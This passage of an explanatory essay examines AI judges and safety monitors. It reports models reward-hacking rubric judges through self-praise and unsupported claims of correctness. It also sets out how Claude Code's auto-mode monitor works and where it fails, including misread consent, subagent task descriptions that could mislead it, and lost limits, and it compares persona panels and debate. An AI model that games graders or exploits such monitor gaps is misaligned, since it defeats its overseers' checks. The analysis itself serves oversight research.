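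Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. The same starting model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses before this training and 1.1% after training on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone. The fragments helped most with the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test also used a fixed set of responses, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to watch a model find them. The judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was large, since the researchers treated a score above 0.5 as completing the task. In six of eight experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to get the bonus. On a test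 of health questions, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The model was slow to discover self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at about step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus that rewarded particular words. The researchers relate this to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps,

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1 - q)}{q\,(1 - p)},$$

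where $p$ is the share of successful answers that have the feature and $q$ is the same share among unsuccessful answers. The ratio was 0.53 for self-praise and 1.09 for the particular words. Self-praise was thus rarer in successful answers, and the reward for doing the task well initially worked against it. Six cases of exploitation are too few to establish the explanation, but the delay has a practical consequence: a short trial run can end before the model finds the judge's weakness.

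*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on science questions came to assert that its own answers were good, though nobody had planted this behaviour. The model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score, and then trained on a judge's scores. By step 600, a keyword search found claims of being correct or meeting the requirements in 75.2% of its answers. One answer claimed to contain a full derivation but gave none, and it received a perfect score. Another model's answer to the same question, which included actual formulas, received 0.648. The researchers suggest that the larger model's answers contained some claims like these and that the judge's rewards then made them more common. With a different first stage, in which the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's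 token probabilities, only 1.7% of answers contained such claims.

A stronger judge reduces accidental exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training with GPT-4o mini as the judge to training with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and the paper reports the weighted share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

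An audit before training would have given little warning of this, because GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on answers from the untrained model. The two percentages have different denominators, but the contrast still shows how training can concentrate a judge's mistakes by steering the model toward answers that the judge misgrades. The mistakes were mundane, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or accepting a point that the answer never stated.

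Even the better judge couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric and the untrained model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

### Which defences help

Cleaning a submission can remove text that a human reader wouldn't see. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a system for grant applications that keeps only the readable text and section structure, discarding invisible characters, metadata and hidden layers. It also flags passages that look like instructions and records its changes, because cleaning could otherwise remove legitimate content without the applicant knowing. The design has no test results, and it can't remove a visible persuasive sentence. Markers around the submission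 have the same limit, since they only help a judge recognise where the submitted text begins and ends.

Detectors catch only some injections. Maloyan and Namiot tried three: a search for suspicious phrases, a check for statistically unusual text, and a trained classifier. Each one alone missed 32% to 68% of attacks, depending on the detector and the attack. All three together still missed 19% to 42%. Maloyan and Namiot don't report how often the detectors flagged honest work, which an operator would need to know before rejecting anything automatically. For example, an essay about prompt injection could easily set off a search for suspicious phrases.

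Demanding evidence looks more promising than a general warning about persuasion. When Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the answers with suspicious claims and told it to give no credit for claims alone, the average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The instruction worked much better than the warning in the persuasion study, perhaps because it specified the exact fault and a missing derivation is easy to notice once a judge looks for it. But they regraded only the suspicious answers, so the result doesn't show whether honest answers would also lose marks. For their final evaluation, they required a different judge to quote the supporting passage for each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

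Operators can also change what the judge sees or rewards. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compares the response with the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to 0% on primary-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues caution that judges often need the question there. An operator can also withhold an agent's explanations from its monitor. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and reduced reward on the original task only slightly.

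Retraining a judge on its known failures is worthwhile, but the retraining has to continue as training exposes new ones. People can find these failures by reading a sample of high-scoring answers during training, especially when the training judge's scores keep rising and a stronger judge's don't. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the model's results on an independent health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

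Bicakci's design leaves every funding decision to a human panel. Where that would cost too much, an operator could have the AI judge each submission with and without its remarks about its own quality, as with the complaints narrated by "Me", and send it to a person only if the verdict changes. The reviewer should see which remarks changed the verdict, since people can also be misled by a claim of expert approval.

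## A deployed monitor that does not read the agent's explanations

In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model acts as a monitor and approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, the day Willison published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor, so the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. But the monitor still has to rely on text from the operator and the user, and sometimes on text from another agent.

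### One decision from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses an incident from the company's internal log as an example of what the monitor should block. In such a case, a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

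Claude Code first decides whether the command needs a review. File reads and searches don't, because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder don't either, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Everything else goes to the monitor, including web requests, file operations outside the project and most shell commands, such as this deletion.

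The software then assembles the monitor's input from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands themselves. It removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to the tool calls, and the tool results. In this case the monitor reads the request to clean up and the command to delete, but not the list of branches that the server returned. If the agent had said that nobody used those branches any more, the monitor wouldn't have read that either.

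The monitor checks the command against its block rules, looks for an exception, and then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Its instructions require it to assess what a command would really do, including the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs. Here the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the monitor should block it. Claude Code tells the agent why and asks it to find a safer way forward without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

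### Why a monitor might do better with less to read

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the monitor's input because an agent could rationalise a dangerous action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. An agent can do this without being deceptive. Most of the incidents that shaped the design involved an agent that was trying to help and went further than the user wanted.

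Tool results pose a different risk because they can contain prompt injections from files and web pages. The monitor can often do without them. If a hostile file causes the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the monitor doesn't need to read the file to recognise that the user never asked for this. But leaving out tool results sometimes removes useful information. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

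Anthropic compared this input with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse on real overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because its input no longer included the request. Anthropic published no figures for either alternative. Because the first alternative added the messages and the tool results together, the comparison can't show whether the agent's arguments or the longer transcript made the monitor worse.

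Later changes suggest that the source of the extra text matters more than its length. When Anthropic strengthened the monitor during 2026, it mainly added context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Claude Code's own software runs a status check to detect unsaved work, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as typically reviewing both an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Auto mode's monitor does not read that reasoning. It can still catch a rule-breaking command from an agent that hides its intentions, but it would miss intentions revealed only in the reasoning of an agent whose commands look harmless.

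The monitor presumably still reads some of the agent's own words, because a comment inside a script or a message attached to a code change is part of the command. Anthropic's documentation describes the restricted input only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the monitor. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review as part of the agent's own model requests, and the input there could differ. Using a separate request also matters for self-attribution bias, because it avoids the conversation layout that made models lenient towards their own actions.

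### Two stages and one cautious instruction

The monitor works in two stages. In stage 1, the prompt ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and the model answers yes or no in a single token. Actions that pass can run immediately. If stage 1 flags an action, the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Stage 2 can reuse most of the processing from stage 1, so it needs less computation than a new request would.

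An instruction to err towards blocking counts as a persona instruction here because it gives the monitor an attitude. The table shows Anthropic's results from when the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

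Stage 2 cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms from stage 1. It also let through about five of the roughly 49 overeager actions that stage 1 had flagged.

The difference between the rows can't be attributed to the cautious instruction alone. Stage 2 also reasons before it answers, and it receives only the actions that stage 1 flagged. Because the pipeline blocks an action only when both stages flag it, adding a second stage can only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. Even a coin toss in place of stage 2 would have moved both rates in the same directions. To isolate the instruction's effect, an experimenter would have to run both versions on every action, once with reasoning and once without.

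Stage 2 seems to do more than change the threshold. Under the equal-variance assumption, changing only the threshold to reach 0.4% false positives would have raised the false negative rate on overeager actions to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the false positives and false negatives come from different sets of actions.

The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% can't be a simple count, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, so it may be an average over several runs. It may also be optimistic, because Anthropic adjusted stage 1 using the same cases. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any dangerous action that went unnoticed. If the 10,000 tool calls include file reads and other actions that skip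 the monitor, the 0.4% rate would be higher among the actions it reviewed.

Anthropic says 17% is a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks entirely, but is arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads every request. It advises against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

### How other models and prompts compare

A different model in the same job could make very different errors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable answer and one showing misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included harmful or insecure answers, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting a loophole in the task. False negative rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54).

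Yang and colleagues also compared prompts. One described the monitor as a rigorous safety auditor and asked only for a verdict. Another left out that description, told the monitor to be conservative, and required it to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported.

| Monitor | Auditor prompt: missed / false alarms | Evidence prompt: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% |
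| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% |

For the first three models, the evidence prompt mostly lowered the threshold for flagging, and $d'$ fell slightly. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Oddly, the prompt led three monitors to flag more of the acceptable answers, even though it told them to be conservative and to report nothing without sufficient evidence. Yang and colleagues think the demand for quotations encouraged the monitors to read too much into the text. The comparison doesn't isolate the persona's effect, because the prompts also differ in their instructions and output format.

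These monitors could read the full answer, sometimes with its reasoning, and most of the models date from 2025, so their error rates can't be compared directly with auto mode's. The training results may be more relevant. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor to recognise insecure code, its false negative rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of the coding answers that exploited loopholes. Anthropic similarly tuned auto mode's monitor to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the problems for which it had real examples. A low miss rate on those would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent pursuing its own goal.

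### Policies that operators write in prose

The prompt for auto mode's monitor has no slot for a job title or a character, but an operator can still considerably change what it blocks. At launch, the prompt was a fixed template with three slots, for what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. By November 2026, Anthropic's configuration guide listed four, because block rules had been split into hard rules, which always apply, and soft rules, which a written exception or an explicit request from the user can override.

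The entries are ordinary sentences, and the guide suggests writing them as one would describe the company's systems to a new engineer. They are therefore easy to write but subject to the wording effects described earlier. Omissions can matter more than wording. An operator who writes a new list of hard rules and forgets to include the defaults deletes the built-in rule against sending data outside the company.

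Unlike in OpenAI's Auto-review, one developer can add an exception that overrides a soft rule set by the organisation. An organisation that wants a firm limit has to use a hard rule or, for actions that must never run, a separate permission rule that blocks the action before it reaches the monitor.

The monitor also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that often sits in the project. Anthropic doesn't let the monitor take its policy settings from a project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could then include its own exemptions. CLAUDE.md could carry some of the same risk, though the guide presents it as a place for conventions such as "never force push". Claude Code can also draft policy entries for its own monitor, based on the project's files and the commands it recently ran. The user can edit the entries later but has to accept or discard the draft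 as a whole, so a hurried user might approve more than they meant to.

### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, it counted a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, it counted the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one.

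The agent's prose can't be the cause, because the monitor never read it. The evidence came from the user's messages, which the monitor needs so that it can allow what the user asked for. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules are at least more specific. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, but an approval that also names the branch can, normally for one action only. The monitor also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". It finds these limits by rereading the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

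A user message may contain text the user didn't write, such as a pasted email or error report, which the monitor receives under the user's role marker. Hard rules offer some protection because apparent consent can't override them.

### When the "user" is another agent

Claude Code can split up a task by starting subagents, each with its own conversation. The main agent writes each subagent's instructions, which arrive as a user message. A monitor that looked only at the subagent's conversation would attribute those instructions to the user, even if the real user had never mentioned anything in them.

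Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the monitor can still compare it with the real user's request and refuse the delegation. Here the monitor has to read the agent's prose, because it is reviewing the task description. An agent could try to mislead the monitor through that description, which it can't do when it runs a command directly.

While a subagent works, the monitor reviews its actions the same way it reviews the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the monitor reviews its work and final report, because a prompt injection could have hijacked it even if its original task was legitimate. If the monitor finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top, so the protection depends on the main agent heeding the warning. The monitor now also reviews messages between agents, although the default rules allow them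 within the same session.

### Results since the launch

In August 2026, Anthropic published several new tests to support making auto mode the default. In the largest, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. The testers became less careful with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

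This is good evidence that routine clicking is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose. The study also reports no false positive rate for either side, so part of the gap could come from different thresholds.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the monitor, and Apollo then tested the improved version on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original monitor had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The false negative rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that gain comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied, but the results on unseen attacks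 suggest that most of it is genuine.

In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because the average success rate was only 0.09% when the same models ran with permission checks off, which left the monitor almost nothing to prevent. The benefit a monitor can add is clearer in the results for OpenAI's rival product, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

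Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

The August results don't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the 17% from launch remains the only published figure. It may be out of date, since the default monitor is now Claude Sonnet 5 and the rules are much more detailed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess Anthropic's account of its broader monitoring of internal AI use. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it was not an independent test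 of the monitors.

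## Panels and debates of judges with different personas

In auto mode, the same model gives both the first and second opinions. An operator could instead run several judges with different personas, such as strict, lenient and expert, on each item and take the majority verdict. With three judges, the majority verdict corrects one judge's mistake only if the other two don't make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

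Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which has probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

If three judges each err on 10% of items, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the judges always err on the same items, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

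Real panels fall somewhere in between. If $K$ judges each have error rate $e$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, then the share of the panel that is wrong on an item has variance

$$\frac{1}{K}\,e(1-e)\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

When this variance is low, wrong votes are spread over many items, where the other judges can outvote them, rather than concentrated on a few. A panel of $n$ independent judges would have variance $e(1-e)/n$, so the correlated panel is equivalent to $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent judges. That number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges the operator adds.

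The table assumes that the three judges all give the same verdict on a fraction $\rho$ of items and err independently on the rest.

| Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Other patterns of dependence with the same $\rho$ would give different majority error rates. The number of effective votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but doesn't predict its accuracy.

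### How independent real judges are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

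Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and people disagree on many of the items. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes (2.0) when the judges had to choose the better of two responses.

The errors of more capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority verdict was still right 93.3% of the time because each judge was rarely wrong.

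Independent errors alone don't make a judge useful, since one that guesses at random makes them too. Hossain and colleagues had five smaller models compare pairs of responses, then added the same five models prompted to rate each response first. The panel's effective number of independent votes rose from 2.8 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority verdict fell from 70.5% to 60.3%. Part of the fall came from ties, which counted as wrong, but even if half of them had been resolved correctly, the larger panel would have scored only about 67%.

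Counting every vote as separate evidence also leads to overconfidence when comparing two systems. In one category of questions, a test that treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations found a significant difference in 79% of resampled sets, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

### One model under several personas

Giving one model several personas is cheaper and simpler than using several models, but it may add little, because the personas may only shift the threshold at which the model flags an action. Suppose the model gives an action the same suspicion score under every persona, and the strict persona flags scores above 0.5, the neutral one above 1 and the lenient one above 1.5. An action that scores 1.2 gets two votes to flag it, and one that scores 0.8 gets one. The majority therefore flags exactly the actions that score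 above 1, so the panel always gives the same verdict as the neutral judge, at three times the cost.

The operator can also easily bias this panel. If the operator replaces the lenient persona with another strict one whose threshold is 0.6, the majority flags everything above 0.6.

Personas might do better than this if they direct the model's attention to different faults. The measurements aren't encouraging, but they don't rule that out. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels and found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At 0.53, three judges count as about 1.5 independent votes, and adding more can't raise the total above 1.9. The panel still beat each of its 21 members, so a panel can be useful even with few independent votes.

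The evidence on prompts is mixed. In one dataset used by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a model's errors under the two prompt formats was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. In another, it was 0.19 higher. However, rating responses separately changes the task more than a persona usually does, and the accuracy figures above suggest that some of the apparent independence was noise.

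*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is the most direct test of personas. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, given the personas of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. They voted separately, read each other's arguments, and voted again. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. The second round of arguments mostly repeated the first.

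Ji also rewrote the persona prompts automatically. The best rewrite, which changed the skeptic's prompt, raised accuracy by 5.8 points on 120 new items and by 5.0 points in a repeat. But 49 of the 120 items were judged wrongly under every version tested.

It is less clear whether the panel beat a single judge. The panel was 8.5 points more accurate on one dataset and 4.4 points less accurate on another, but the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the panel's. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel was slightly less accurate on the first dataset.

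### Voting and debate with an answer key

Laddha and colleagues also tested panels of judges without personas on the student answers from their persona experiment. As before, each judge saw a reference answer and gave a binary verdict. The researchers tried all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. Accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, and the best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, or about 40 verdicts, which could easily be chance.

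They attribute the tiny gain to the judges making the same errors, though they did not measure how correlated those errors were. The suspected labelling errors in this set of answers could also explain the tiny gain, because wrong labels would have left the panels almost no room to improve.

In the debate experiment, three judges gave verdicts and then criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they never became unanimous, the majority decided. All seven panels with the standard length limit scored 0.69 to 3.29 points lower than their strongest member did alone. When the judges disagreed at the start in one of these panels, a judge with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases.

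The strongest member is a demanding baseline. The two panels that mixed different models scored 1.0 and 1.3 points above the average of their members' individual scores, so debate could still help an operator who doesn't know which judge is best. But an operator with an answer key can identify the best judge by testing each one on a labelled sample. Judges also have little to discuss when they only decide whether two answers match, so these results may not apply to harder questions.

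### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

In the AI safety literature, "debate" usually means that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, a way to supervise AI work that people can't fully check themselves. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone might recognise it once the opposing model points it out. The proposal relies on the idea that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

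Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge can question the model. Consultancy simulates a person relying on one persuasive adviser.

Some evidence suggests that debate also helps in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems from the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge. In ordinary training, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against its solutions, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. The critic has to be constrained, though, or it may also learn to exploit the judge. Because the critic was rewarded for winning, the result is only weak evidence about whether a "critic" persona alone would help.

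### Persona judges that did better than people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked whether debate works when the judge already has strong beliefs. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o debaters. The debaters could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

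The researchers then replaced the people with AI judges. Some were GPT-4o with a persona copied from a participant. The persona included the participant's age, gender, education, income and politics, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
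| GPT-4o with persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The gain was already 7.5 points when debaters knew nothing about the judge, so most of it doesn't depend on tailored arguments. It also doesn't seem to come from imitating the participants well. After debate, persona judges agreed with the person they imitated 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without personas. Given each group's accuracy, agreement would have been about 61% for the persona judges and 58% for the others if their errors had been independent of the participants' errors. The judges without personas therefore seem to have shared more errors with the participants than the persona judges did.

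The content of the personas may explain part of the gain. Rahman and colleagues chose claims that resembled the survey questions, so a judge assessing a claim about hydroxychloroquine might have a persona that already included the participant's belief about whether the drug works. That belief would help the judge if it was right and hurt if it was wrong. The beliefs may not have been very misleading overall, since sceptical participants were right about 62.0% of the claims before any debate, nearly as often as mainstream ones (64.2%).

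Other differences between the prompts may matter too. In the published consultancy prompts, the judge without a participant's persona is still called an "expert judge", which is a persona of a kind. The version with a participant's persona drops those words and adds a rule that evidence counts as verified only if it comes with a source. If the debate prompts differ in the same way, some of the gain could come from that rule. Testing an irrelevant persona in an otherwise identical prompt would have helped to separate these explanations.

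Even if the personas caused the whole gain, the result would not show that varied personas protect oversight, because each debate had one judge and the experiment never combined the verdicts of judges with different beliefs.

### A follow-up in which false beliefs prevailed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. These results agree with the earlier study.

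The results for AI judges were very different. GPT-4o judges without an assigned belief were right 86.4% of the time before debate and 84.8% after it. When a system prompt assigned them a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, they were right 53.8% of the time before debate and 60.9% after. The judges with personas therefore finished about 24 points below those without, whereas in the COVID-19 study they finished at least 7.5 points above.

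The two studies differ in how closely the persona's beliefs bear on the question. Carro and colleagues chose each false belief so that it implied the wrong answer, and the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a false belief could lower their accuracy a lot. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one. The COVID-19 personas had a mixture of beliefs, often only loosely related to the claim. The content of a persona's beliefs probably matters more than whether the judge has a persona at all.

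Debate didn't reliably correct judges' false beliefs. The accuracy of these judges rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

### What happens when the personas vote

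Carro and colleagues also built three-judge panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs. Each debate went to two panels, one with two judges assigned the true belief and one with two assigned the false belief. The panels differed only in the belief assigned to one judge.

When the panels had to reach a consensus, those with a true-belief majority were initially right 92.6% of the time. The average over both kinds of panel was 49.0%, which implies that panels with a false-belief majority were right only about 5% of the time. Changing one judge's persona was therefore enough to reverse most verdicts. This case is extreme because the beliefs nearly determined the answers, but it shows that a majority vote offers little protection against whoever chooses the personas.

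Discussion made the panels slightly less accurate. When the judges had to agree, average accuracy fell to 44.0%, and accuracy in panels with a true-belief majority fell to 81.9%. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority (25.1% versus 8.2%), so discussion mostly led judges to conform to the majority.

The best evidence that diversity helps comes from panels of seven judges with a mixture of models and demographic personas. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the experiment varied models and personas together, so it can't show whether the personas contributed anything. The mixture of models seems the more likely cause, because a single model makes similar errors under different personas.

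### Choosing who argues and who gives way

Personas also affect which side wins a debate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had four models judge 131 everyday conflicts under 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The models rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). The researchers chose conflicts that had divided human readers, so there was no correct answer.

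Politics and personality had the strongest effects. In three of the four models, authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left ones least. Pairs of personas that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. Libertarian, open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer. An operator could therefore favour one side by giving it the more stubborn persona, even with equal numbers on both sides.

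The speaking order can have a similar effect. In the panel of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, Ji found that the verdict tended to shift toward the view of whichever persona spoke first. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending only on the order, but it varied by 4 points or less on the other five datasets.

For questions of fact, varied personas are a weak substitute for different models or different evidence. The case for them is better on contested questions, because people disagree and a single default judge may hide that. But the operator has to decide whose views to include and how much weight to give them, and a persona may represent its group badly, so presenting the resulting majority as neutral would be misleading.

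The operator of such a panel should fix the personas, speaking order and voting rule before seeing any verdicts, and record each judge's verdict as well as the majority's. A small set of items with trusted labels can show whether the panel beats its best member. Hossain and colleagues used such a set to choose between voting methods. On eight new factual datasets, this procedure led them to a plain majority vote every time.

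Disagreement between personas can also help decide which items a person should review. In the threshold example, the strict and lenient personas disagree about actions that score between 0.5 and 1.5, where the verdict depends most on the instructions. With the distributions from the earlier monitor example, 24% of all actions would fall in this range. Most operators would need personas with closer thresholds to keep the number of reviews manageable.
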